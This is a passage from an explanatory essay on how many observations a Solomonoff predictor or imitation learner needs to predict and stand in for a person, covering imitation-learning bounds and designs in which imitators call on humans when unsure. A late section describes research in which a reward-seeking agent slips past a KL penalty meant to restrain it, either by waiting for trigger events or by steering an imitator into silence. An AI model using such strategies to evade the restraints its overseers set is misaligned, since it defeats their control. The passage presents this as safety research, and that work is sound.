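If the frames don't favor either theory, the choice between them depends on how long each takes to write down. One commenter argues against titotal that Newton's law is our default because we learn it first and find flat space obvious, and that Einstein's equation is short to a mind as familiar with curved spaces as we are with flat ones. titotal answers that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and simply give it a constant acceleration, which is quicker and looks identical. The commenter replies that this confuses a theory that is short to state with one that is quick to compute. That reply is correct for the Solomonoff predictor, since its weights depend on length and not on running time. But constant acceleration is also short to state, so titotal's point about the apple still holds.

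titotal does concede that general relativity was a simple theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. The history supports this. According to *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), hardly anyone but Einstein thought that Mercury's orbit called for a new theory, and physicists had not yet observed, or mostly even thought of, the phenomena that later confirmed it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, concludes from the scarcity of data that compressing observations cannot explain the discovery, which also took a leap to a new hypothesis. A Solomonoff predictor needs no such leap because the hypothesis is already on its list. It does still need evidence that favours it, and Einstein had two centuries of physics to draw on where the webcam has three pictures.

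Another reply concerns the other 22 million bits. A commenter estimates that the fundamental laws of physics fit into less than a kilobyte (about 8,000 bits), while a few images supply megabytes. A single frame could hold the laws many times over, so the lower bound of K/b does not refute Yudkowsky. Shadows, highlights and water drops on the apple might also reveal a good deal about light and three-dimensional space.

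But a hypothesis about pixels needs, as well as laws, what the commenters call bridge rules, which connect the laws to the picture. These rules specify that there is a camera, that it stands on a planet of a certain size, and that the planet has apples. One commenter expects them to take far more bits than the laws, and expects AIXI to prefer somewhat more complicated laws if they make the bridge rules shorter. The first commenter thinks a megabyte might cover the rules and would be surprised if an ideal reasoner needed a terabyte of video. Nobody in the exchange calculates either length, so these are guesses.

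titotal demonstrates a further difficulty by using computer graphics for the apple and the grass in the post. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reader of titotal's blog adds that an animation need not follow any physics. Some commenters answer that a rendered apple is still evidence about the world of whoever rendered it, and that a reasoner could consider which universes would produce people who make such pictures. That is possible in principle, but it makes the bridge rules even longer.

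Judging by the calculation, titotal is right that three frames would not make general relativity a leading explanation of the fall. The theory could rank high only if it were part of the shortest account of everything in the frames, and nobody has shown that it is.

### Learners that start with no knowledge

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* grants, for the sake of argument, that the three frames contain enough information, but objects that no learner starting from nothing could extract it. Data can determine an answer that would still take too long to find. A map determines the shortest route through 200 cities, but finding it by trying every route would take longer than the universe has existed. The essay argues that learning proceeds in steps that build on each other, and that a learner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it got somewhere else. On this view, a design that happens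 to suit a learner to discovering gravity is itself built-in knowledge, which also had to come from somewhere. The essay concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is a mathematical impossibility.

Readers of *That Alien Message* raised a related objection in 2008. One pointed out that the story is believable because its people already know the physics of their own world and can adapt that physics to fit the grid, whereas a machine that has seen only three frames has nothing to adapt. Another commenter answered that a reasoner could in principle try every body of background knowledge and keep whichever best explains the film.

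This is in effect what a Solomonoff predictor does, and since the K-bit limit holds for it, "mathematical impossibility" is too strong. But a count of timesteps leaves out the computation the predictor needs. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), the reader gjm points out that even a version restricted to programs of limited length would need more computation than the observable universe could supply, if the limit were high enough to be useful. Yudkowsky doesn't claim otherwise, and in the 2008 essay he says he would bet that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its data efficiently. The K/b floor is therefore probably far too optimistic for any learner that someone could build.

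How much built-in knowledge a fast learner needs is a separate question. One commenter on the 2023 essay argues that whatever lets a toddler learn from a few examples must fit into the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. The author replies that a genome produces a brain only with the help of living cells, which may hold much more information. Even without the cells, a gigabyte is 8 billion bits, thousands of times as much as the invented million-bit source. That leaves room for a newborn to start with much of what it takes to predict other people.

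## How many timesteps it takes to predict a person

In the 2019 discussion, Cohen used h for the number of timesteps AIXI needs before it can predict human behaviour, and used the same h for a Solomonoff predictor trained on what people do. Cohen did not specify how good the predictions had to be, so h has no definite value.

### What h measures

Anna's choices are partly unpredictable, so the target is a small excess loss rather than perfect prediction. Write L_t for the expected excess loss at timestep t. For a target of e bits per timestep, h is the number of timesteps after which the running average stays at or below e:

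$$h(e)=\min\Big\{n:\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}L_t\le e\ \text{ for every } m\ge n\Big\}.$$

The average loss over the first m timesteps is at most K/m, so h(e) is at most K/e. The definition allows bad mistakes after h if they are rare enough to keep the average low. If it instead required a low loss at every later timestep, h would have no useful upper bound, because a mistake can come arbitrarily late.

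Knowing how unpredictable people are helps in choosing e sensibly. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising the words of ordinary conversation are, given the words before them, and found about 13 bits per second. Speakers are probably a little more predictable than that, because someone who could also see their gestures might predict them better. For typed English, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a classic figure of about 1 bit per character. A target of 0.01 bits per character therefore allows an excess loss of roughly 1 per cent of even a good predictor's loss.

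The range of situations matters too. If Anna only ever fills in timesheets, a few thousand bits might describe everything she does, and h is small. If she runs a company from her keyboard, much more of her character and knowledge will show.

The number of timesteps also depends on whether the aim is to predict one person or people in general. A predictor of Anna must learn her brother's name, but a predictor of people in general, faced with a stranger, only has to give each possible name about the right probability.

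Learning about many people at once is cheaper than learning about each from scratch. With records of N people, the total excess loss is at most about

$$K_{\text{shared}}+K_1+K_2+\dots+K_N,$$

where the first term covers what people have in common and each K_i covers what is peculiar to person i. Suppose the shared part takes a billion bits and each individual another 10 million (both figures are invented). A thousand people then cost at most 11 billion bits, or 11 million each, whereas Anna alone would cost 1.01 billion.

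### Estimates of a person's complexity

Nobody can compute K for a person, so researchers have instead estimated how much information a person inherits, remembers or expresses. K may be smaller than these estimates if the information contains patterns. It may also be larger, because a list of everything Anna remembers does not specify what she does with it.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the total is about 6.2 billion bits. Zheng and Meister consider a figure of this size a vast overestimate of what genes contribute to the brain, because only a small fraction of the bases encode genes and the brain does not use all of those genes. People's genomes are also nearly identical, so almost all of this information belongs to the shared part. The genome does not include what Anna has learned or what living cells contribute.

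The best-known estimate of how much a person learns comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used measured rates of learning and forgetting to estimate what adults retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the experiments. People read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to discount sensible guesses. Dividing the information retained by the study time gave about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, this comes to somewhat more than a billion bits.

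Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The figure also measures what people can recognise, which may be much less than the material contained. A photograph file may hold millions of bits, but Landauer estimates that remembering an item well enough to pick it out later takes only 10 to 14 bits. The smaller number matters for predicting Anna, because details she did not retain cannot affect what she types.

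*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English speaker has to learn about the language. For each kind of knowledge, it compares a learner's uncertainty before and after learning. It treats the meaning of a word as a small region in a space of about 300 dimensions, and calculates that learning a word supplies about 1 bit per dimension. For 40,000 words and idioms, this comes to 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits and their frequencies 80,000. Grammar adds only about 700 bits, an estimate based on the number of ways to parse 111 textbook sentences.

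The total is 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. It doesn't include the conventions of conversation, any knowledge of which words are likely to follow which, or Anna's opinions and memories. A predictor of her typing would need all of these.

By far the largest figure comes from synapses, the connections between neurons, whose strengths are thought to store most of what a brain learns. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, reconstructed a tiny volume of rat brain from electron microscope images. They looked for pairs of synapses between the same two nerve fibres. The two synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. In 17 pairs the typical spread was about 8 per cent, while synapses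 in general differed in size by a factor of up to 60. A synapse could therefore have 26 distinguishable strengths, which is 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammalian brains.

Zheng and Meister get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits by using 5 bits for each of about 10¹⁴ synapses. They call this a vast overestimate as well, because it assumes that every combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. K for a policy may be far smaller still, since many synapse settings could produce the same behaviour. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes a person's policy as an encoding of the brain's state with enough detail to represent the brain's strategy, which may be a small part of what synapses could hold.

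Zheng and Meister get a much tighter limit from how fast people take in information. A champion who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Another memorised a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second. Most activities they list fall between 5 and 18 bits per second, although reading and recognising objects can reach 45 or 50. At 10 bits per second, somebody who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. Adding the genome brings the total to about 4 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 5 gigabytes.

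Zheng and Meister answer the objection that people also learn unconsciously, perhaps much faster, with the example of kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. Even if the kittens' brains adapted completely, they learned only that lines lie within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about 2 bits. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of the body. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits per second count only choices that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. This is the right count for a predictor of Anna's typing, but a predictor of her exact movements on video would have more to learn.

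### Why physics does not settle the matter

A program could also describe Anna indirectly, by simulating the whole universe and pointing to her. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for known physics would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. Pointing to Anna would take about 111 more bits: 75 to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed (numbered by age), 3 to pick out the Earth, and 33 to pick out one of 7 billion people. With the 20,000-byte program, the total is about 160,000 bits, roughly an eightieth of the estimate for language alone.

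This total leaves out random noise, which Hutter lists among the things a complete theory has to specify but sets aside in this calculation. Known physics gives only probabilities for quantum events, and tiny differences in the early universe grew into differences in where galaxies and planets formed. A simulation that generated the random events anew would almost certainly not contain Anna.

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that all the histories allowed by quantum mechanics may be simple to describe together, while describing any single one takes an enormous amount of information. In the same way, "a random number between 0 and 1" is a short description, but writing out one such number takes endless digits. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* objects that science is about the information in the single history we observe. Predicting Anna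 also depends on information about this history, since she doesn't exist in most of the others.

A predictor does not need every random event since the Big Bang, only those that affected how Anna behaves. The length of the physics route is therefore roughly

$$160{,}000+111+\log_2\frac{1}{q}\ \text{ bits},$$

where q is the probability that the simulation puts somebody who behaves like Anna at the chosen place. The last term has to cover the accidents of evolution that led to her genome and the accidents of her life that led to her memories. It might be nearly as large as the estimates for genome and memory combined. It could also be much smaller, if evolution tends to produce similar minds whatever the accidents. Nobody seems to have estimated q. The program would also have to find Anna's keystrokes among the simulated particles and show the simulated Anna whatever appears on the real one's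 screen. The physics route might still turn out to be the shortest, but the figure of 160,000 bits is no evidence that it is.

### From bits to years

The table uses three values of K. The lowest is close to the estimate for language, the middle one is Landauer's estimate, and the highest is the genome plus a century of learning. Each range runs from the K/b floor to the K/e ceiling, using 8 bits per character and a target excess loss of 0.01 bits per character. For longer timesteps, both figures grow in proportion to the number of characters. The last column assumes that Anna types 10 characters a second for eight hours every day, or about 100 million characters a year. Only experts type that fast, and none can do so all day, so a real record would take several times longer.

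| K | Characters | Messages of 100 characters | Pages of 2,000 characters | Time at the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ bits | 1.25 million to 1 billion | 12,500 to 10 million | 625 to 500,000 | 4 days to 10 years |
| 10⁹ bits | 125 million to 100 billion | 1.25 million to 1 billion | 62,500 to 50 million | 1.2 to 950 years |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ bits | 5 billion to 4 trillion | 50 million to 40 billion | 2.5 million to 2 billion | 48 to 38,000 years |

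These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. Counting in pages instead of characters divides the number of timesteps by 2,000 but leaves the years unchanged. A target ten times stricter raises the ceiling tenfold. The value of K matters most, with a factor of 4,000 between the first row and the last. If K were as large as the synapse estimate, even the floor would be about 600,000 years.

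At the higher values, the K-bit limit is almost useless for a single person. A predictor that knows English but nothing about Anna already loses only about 1 bit per character. The limit guarantees an excess loss below 1 bit per character only after K characters, which is about 10 years of typing in the middle row and 380 years in the last.

Yet people get to know a colleague's habits within months. They start with a great deal of knowledge about people, and they don't need a complete model of the colleague. A Solomonoff predictor can benefit from incomplete models too, because the K-bit limit holds relative to any computable model. Suppose that a rough model of Anna has a complexity of K′ and an average excess loss of d bits, where d is less than e. Then

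$$h(e)\le\frac{K'}{e-d}.$$

If a million bits were enough for a model within 0.005 bits per character of the truth, reaching a target of 0.01 bits per character would take at most 200 million characters, or about two years of typing. This holds even if a complete description of Anna would take 4 × 10¹⁰ bits.

The most important unknown is therefore how many bits about a person a model needs, beyond what the predictor already knew, to reach the chosen accuracy. The estimates from genomes, memories and synapses cover everything a person contains rather than only what the model needs, and most of it may hardly affect an ordinary day's typing. For routine office work, the first row of the table seems a better guide than the last, and a predictor that had already read a large library might need less than the first row suggests.

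Recording more people shortens only the time needed to learn what people have in common. A thousand typists produce as much data in one year as Anna would in a thousand. A predictor can learn a lot from their records about how people write, argue and make mistakes, but not facts specific to Anna, such as her brother's name.

The floor is also somewhat optimistic because it assumes that each character provides 8 bits of evidence. A predictor that knows English gets at most about 1 bit per character on average, which raises the floor in the middle row from 1.2 years to about 10 years. Much of that bit may reflect chance in what Anna types and so provide no information about her policy.

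### Situations that rarely or never occur

A predictor with a low average loss on ordinary days may still do badly in unusual situations. Suppose that one in a million of Anna's keystrokes belongs to a reply to a blackmailer. A target of 0.01 bits per keystroke overall would allow an average excess loss of 10,000 bits on each of those keystrokes. A predictor that gave equal probability to all 256 possible characters would lose only 8 bits on each, so the target doesn't effectively limit how badly a predictor can do on these replies.

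If a kind of situation makes up a share p of the timesteps, guaranteeing an average excess loss of e within it takes up to K/(pe) timesteps. Here K can be the complexity that remains after the predictor has learned everything else about Anna. Suppose only 1,000 bits remain, all of them about how she deals with blackmail, and one keystroke in a million is relevant. The upper bound is still 100 billion keystrokes, or 950 years. The lower bound is much smaller, because 125 relevant keystrokes could supply the 1,000 bits at 8 bits each, but she would take more than a year to produce them.

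No amount of recording is enough to determine how Anna would act in a situation that never occurs in the record. Two models of her that differ only in that situation predict the recorded days equally well, so the forecast depends on which model is shorter. That may work well, since a model in which Anna is always honest is shorter than one with an exception for blackmailers. But some people do make exceptions, or panic in a fire after years of calm at their desks. Records of other people in such situations would show how often people do this, but not whether Anna would.

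Dai raised a case of this kind in 2019, asking how an imitation would talk about its childhood if nobody in the recorded house had ever mentioned theirs. Cohen expected a good imitation to have false memories, but did not know how it would come up with them. Cohen also thought the people in the house could practise most of the tasks the imitations would later face, and that the predictor could ask those people what to do in unfamiliar situations.

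## From predicting a person to acting in that person's place

A predictor of Anna's typing becomes an imitator when a computer samples from its predictions and carries out the samples as actions. The predictor always continued a history that Anna had written, but the imitator continues one that includes its own actions. If it sends a supplier an offer that Anna would never have made, the supplier's reply may be unlike anything in her record, leaving the imitator little evidence for choosing its next action. The K-bit limit doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to data that come from Anna.

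### How one mistake leads to others

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how many mistakes this can cause. If an imitator acts in episodes of T timesteps and, in the situations that Anna herself gets into, chooses a different action from hers with an average probability of ε per timestep, the chance of at least one such mistake in an episode is at most Tε. After the first mistake, every later action may be wrong too, so an episode can contain up to T mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 10 mistakes per episode, whereas a predictor that only watched Anna would make 0.1 on average.

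*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that growth at this rate can occur, with an example that works roughly as follows. Anna keeps a log with two possible entries, and each entry must repeat the one before. The imitator miscopies one entry in a thousand. If it always copies from Anna's log, it gets 0.1 of every 100 entries wrong on average. If it copies from its own log, a slip makes every later entry wrong until a second slip reverses it, and it gets 4.7 of the first 100 entries wrong on average. Over 1,000 entries, the averages are 1 and 284.

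One remedy is to show the imitator what Anna would do after its mistakes. Ross and colleagues call their version DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The imitator first trains on a record of Anna acting. It then acts itself, while Anna notes at each timestep what she would have done. Her notes are added to the record, the imitator trains again on everything, and the cycle repeats. The expected loss over T timesteps is then about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the imitator itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if Anna takes over straight afterwards. If she can steer a drifting car back into its lane within seconds, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. But u may be as large as T if the wrong action was a bank transfer, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

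### How many episodes an imitator needs

Theorists long took the T² result as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger to behaviour cloning, which trains on a fixed record. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revisited the comparison in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The T² bound takes ε as given, so it doesn't show how many episodes are needed to make ε small.

A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that Anna's choices involve no chance and that the learner has a list of N candidate policies, one of which is hers. Take any policy that departs from hers somewhere in an episode with probability p. The chance that it agrees with all of n recorded episodes is (1 − p)^n, which is at most exp(−pn). After

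$$n=\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{p}$$

episodes, the chance that any policy this bad still fits the record is at most δ. The length of an episode doesn't appear in the formula, because a longer episode also gives a wrong policy more chances to be caught. If p and δ are both 1 per cent, a list of about a million policies (20 bits) takes about 1,850 episodes, and each doubling of the list adds only 69.

For people whose choices do involve chance, the learner picks the policy that gave the recorded actions the highest probability. This is the same as minimising the total loss in bits. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting guarantee. If we score each episode between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected score falls short of the person's by at most

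$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of episodes needed again does not depend on T. Keeping the shortfall to at most 0.1 takes about 3,700 episodes for the 20-bit list and 139 million for a list of a million bits. Making the shortfall ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes, compared with ten times as many in the deterministic case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reports that this slower rate is unavoidable if the person being imitated may act suboptimally.

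The logarithm of N has the same role here as K in the K/e estimate, and it can depend on the episode length T. If the learner allows a separate rule for every timestep, N is the number of possible rules per timestep raised to the power T, so its logarithm grows in proportion to T. The guarantee doesn't depend on T only if one fairly compact policy covers the whole episode, as it presumably does for a person.

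If a predictor's excess loss in Anna's own situations averages e bits per timestep, a standard inequality also limits how much outcomes can change when the imitator acts in her place. Over an episode of T timesteps, the probability of any outcome shifts by at most √(Te ln 2 / 2). For a message of 100 characters, the probability can shift by up to 19 percentage points at 0.001 bits per character, and by up to 59 points at 0.01 bits, the target used earlier for estimating h.

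### When the guarantee fails

These bounds assume that the person's true policy is on the list. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it isn't, which is the normal case for a neural network of limited size. Even if one policy on the list is close to the person's, training on log loss may select another whose squared distance is larger by a factor that grows with T. They prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each timestep has this weakness. A method that compares whole episodes can avoid it, but takes an impractical amount of computation.

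People also make slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) suppose that at each timestep the person has probability η of taking an action other than the one their best policy would choose. The learner sees only the actual actions but has to do as well as the best policy. If it learns from a fixed record, the number of episodes it needs grows like (1 − η)^(−T) for episodes of T timesteps. With a slip rate of 5 per cent, only about one in 170 episodes of 100 timesteps is free of slips, and almost no episode of 1,000 timesteps is. If the learner can instead act and ask the same error-prone person what to do in each situation it reaches, the number grows only like T². In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, learners that got noisy advice on their own attempts did much better than learners that copied noisy examples. This difficulty doesn't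 arise if the aim is to imitate Anna as she actually types, including her errors.

Keystrokes are a favourable case because their number is finite. For a robot arm that can move by any amount, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with T, however long the demonstrations are. Because changing the learning procedure can't prevent this, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies other interventions, such as collecting more varied demonstrations.

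An imitator that recognises unfamiliar situations could also stop acting. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes an imitator that follows one policy that fits the record while checking a small set of others that fit equally well. It stops the first time they disagree. Ideally, a car trained only on dry roads would pull over in a blizzard. For deterministic policies, and with a fixed limit on the total loss in an episode, about log N/ε² episodes are enough for the imitator to stop rarely in familiar surroundings and, in new ones, to do little worse than the person until it stops. The imitator needs to see which situations the person encounters in the new surroundings, but not what the person does there.

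### HSIFAUH

Nearly all of this work relies on being able to restart after each episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) compares a driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has only one car. A sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship, and nobody can simulate clients well enough for the representative to practise first.

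The imitators that Cohen proposed in 2019 would also have a single history. During the discussion with Dai, Cohen worked out a design in which the imitators never finish training and call on real people when unsure. The design is called HSIFAUH, which stands for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH".

HSIFAUH learns from several households like the one in Cohen's original proposal, whose members take turns at the computer. Each hypothesis is a possible policy for a household, written as a program that takes what the people see and random bits as input and outputs what the people type. All households share one record, and a label before each observation shows which household received it. The imitator can therefore learn from every household and still act as a particular one when it sees that household's label.

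At every timestep the imitator calculates its expected information gain, which is the expected change in its programs' weights, in bits, from observing the people's next action. If this exceeds a fixed threshold, the people choose the action and the imitator updates the weights. Otherwise the imitator samples an action from the weighted mixture of programs and leaves the weights unchanged, because its own action is not evidence about people.

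The expected information gain is a weighted average over programs. It weights each program's excess loss, meaning the excess loss the mixture would expect at this timestep if that program were the true one, by the program's current weight. If the true program has weight w and the expected information gain is below a threshold g, the mixture's expected excess loss is below g/w. With a threshold of 0.0001 bits and a weight of 1 per cent, it is below 0.01 bits. But if the true program's weight is still 2^(−1,000), the bound is too large to be useful. The programs with nearly all the weight may then agree with each other and be wrong, in which case the expected information gain is below the threshold and the imitator does not ask.

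### What the people remember

Dai noticed that an imitator which doesn't update on its own actions can contradict itself. Asked twice about the weather, it might sample the first answer from a program that models a sunny day and the second from one that models rain. Cohen addressed this by sampling each unbroken run of the imitator's actions jointly, which amounts to drawing one program and keeping it until a human next acts. Answers given before and after a human action could still conflict. Cohen expected these conflicts to become rarer and thought they should be avoidable, but had no solution.

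Another difficulty is that the imitator works much faster than the people do, so when it calls them in halfway through writing a program, they haven't seen the earlier steps. Cohen answered that they could review the last hundred or so actions, look up the instruction that began the project and read the comments in the code. A single action could also be a large chunk of code rather than one character. But this affects what the imitator learns, and Dai concluded that even a perfect HSIFAUH would act like a programmer who forgets everything between timesteps and relies on notes. Cohen agreed, and withdrew the suggestion that it could learn new skills from a textbook.

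The reverse problem arises after people have stepped in, because they remember doing so. Their next action may depend on that memory, but the leading programs describe people who lack it. Cohen first suggested that if people take over one time in a thousand, the imitator would assign a probability of about 1/1,000 to their remembering the last action. Dai replied that a program that models them as always remembering would then gain a lot of weight whenever they stepped in twice in a row, so every call would cause a large update. An imitator that predicted this might call them in every time. Dai proposed giving the programs a record of whether a person had chosen the last action, and Cohen extended this to the whole history of who chose each action.

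### The minimum rule

Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into a set of theorems, with a different rule for asking. The history now includes a mark at every timestep for who chose the action. The imitator ranks its models of the person by their current weight and keeps a leading group. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. These minimums add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and the imitator uses the remaining probability, θ, to ask the person:

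$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{leading group}}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi_{\text{imitator}}(a).$$

If there are only two leading models, and one gives a probability of 0.8 that Anna says yes while the other gives 0.6, the imitator says yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.2. It asks Anna the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

As long as the true policy is in the leading group, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than Anna would. If we include the times when it asks her, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she always acted. For example, if θ is 2 per cent, an action that Anna would take with a probability of one in a million has a total probability of at most 1.02 in a million. These factors multiply over time, so the imitator stays close to Anna only if it asks less and less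 often.

Let w be the prior weight of the true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this policy stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where |A| is the number of possible actions. A finite sum of cubes means that θ must fall towards zero on average, though the questions may never stop altogether. If θ were 1/√t, for instance, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million timesteps.

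The last of their theorems concerns disasters. Let P be the probability that some event would happen within t timesteps if people acted throughout. When P is very small, the probability that it happens with the imitator in charge, while the true policy stays in the leading group, is at most about

$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln 1/P)^3}.$$

This bound approaches zero as P does. Unlike earlier theorems, it doesn't require an upper limit on how bad the event is.

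### The travel agency and the size of the bound

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a travel agent who has three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant, the agent sends four yes-or-no answers to a team that finds one. The answers cover whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and photogenic food. Each answer is yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. Four answers for each of three clients make twelve probabilities to learn, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of tastes than under the client's own.

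The imitator ran for 2¹⁵ (32,768) timesteps with α at 10^(−14). Over 20 runs, it asked the agent an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in about three timesteps out of eight, so the agent handled about 4 per cent of the requests. In one run, after 1,000 timesteps, the leading models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to a particular set of answers for the second client. The imitator therefore chose that set with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11.

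The proven bound is much weaker than this performance. With 17 possible actions and equal prior weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound on disasters is then informative about an event over the whole run only if the event's probability with the agent in charge is below about 10 to the power of −3 × 10¹⁹, which in practice means events the agent would never cause.

The dependence on w is the main reason. For a 99 per cent chance that the true policy stays in the leading group, α has to be a hundredth of w. Then s grows in proportion to 1/w⁴, or 2^(4K) for a policy that takes K bits to describe. Each extra bit of description multiplies s by 16, but raises the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's total excess loss by only one bit. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. The problem arises when many models each differ from the true one at only a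 single timestep, like the 1,023 rivals in Poland and Hutter's example. If instead half of the models are wrong about each action, the true policy's weight roughly doubles each time. Letting the person choose every action for a while at the start would then raise w quickly.

The theorems also assume that the true policy is among the models and that somebody can estimate w well enough to set α. Cohen and colleagues admit that the first assumption is unrealistic in many settings. The bound on disasters further assumes that neither the person nor the surroundings respond differently depending on who chose the earlier actions. People who remember their own keystrokes but not the imitator's would violate this assumption. Dai's memory problem therefore remains for the strongest result, even though the history now contains the marks that Dai suggested.

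### An imitator as a restraint on a reinforcement learner

Developers also use imitators to restrain other systems. They train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model, the imitator. The penalty measures how much evidence, on average, the agent's actions would give an observer that the agent, rather than the imitator, was acting. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, for an ideal Bayesian imitator, this restraint hardly improves as the imitator sees more human behaviour.

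Their proof uses programs with hidden triggers, like the model of Anna that stops matching her next March. For every program that fits the record, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some event that has never happened, then collects as much reward as it can. If the trigger and the search for reward take Δ extra bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one, because both fit the record equally well. If Δ is 200 bits, nobody sampling from the imitator would ever see this behaviour. But an agent that seeks reward can wait for the event and deliberately switch to this behaviour, and its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life will be about 200 bits.

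The number of recorded timesteps doesn't appear in this bound. As the record gets longer, more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest one that hasn't takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

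They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher, with Mixtral as the student, and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral. With a budget of about 29 bits for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. The agent used most of the budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation. With half the budget, it did this only some of the time. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the unmodified Mixtral as a teacher to the agent with the smaller budget in 85 per cent of pairs, and to the agent with the larger budget in 89 per cent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use few bits to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show. It doesn't test whether the strategies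 that earn the most reward are simple, which the theorem also requires.

Cohen and colleagues recommend the minimum rule for the restraint instead. If the true policy is in the leading group, the rule never gives an action more probability than people do, so an agent that stays within a given budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the people. The agent would sometimes have to ask for help or decline to act, and nobody yet knows how to approximate the rule with a practical amount of computation.

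## Why learning to act can take far longer than learning to predict

A lock with a 20-bit code has 1,048,576 possible settings. A Solomonoff predictor that watches the code appear on a screen again and again makes at most about 20 mistakes, because it has to guess each bit only once. An agent that has to open the lock may learn from each try only whether the lock opened. Each failure then rules out a single code, so the agent needs about half a million tries on average.

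Each extra bit in the code adds at most one mistake for the predictor but doubles the number of codes the agent may have to try. At one try per second, the agent would need about 17,000 years on average to find a 40-bit code. In general, if there are N equally likely models of the world, a predictor makes at most about log₂ N mistakes, while an agent can need about N timesteps to learn how to act.

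The agent predicts well even while it fails to open the lock. Before each try it expects the lock to stay shut, and it is right every time except the last. Its total loss on these predictions is 20 bits, the same as the predictor's. If the lock opens halfway through the list of codes, about 1 bit of that loss comes from the half a million failures and 19 bits come from the success, which the agent considered very unlikely. The K-bit limit on total loss therefore holds for the agent too, but it doesn't limit how long the agent goes without reward.

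### How many timesteps N models can cost

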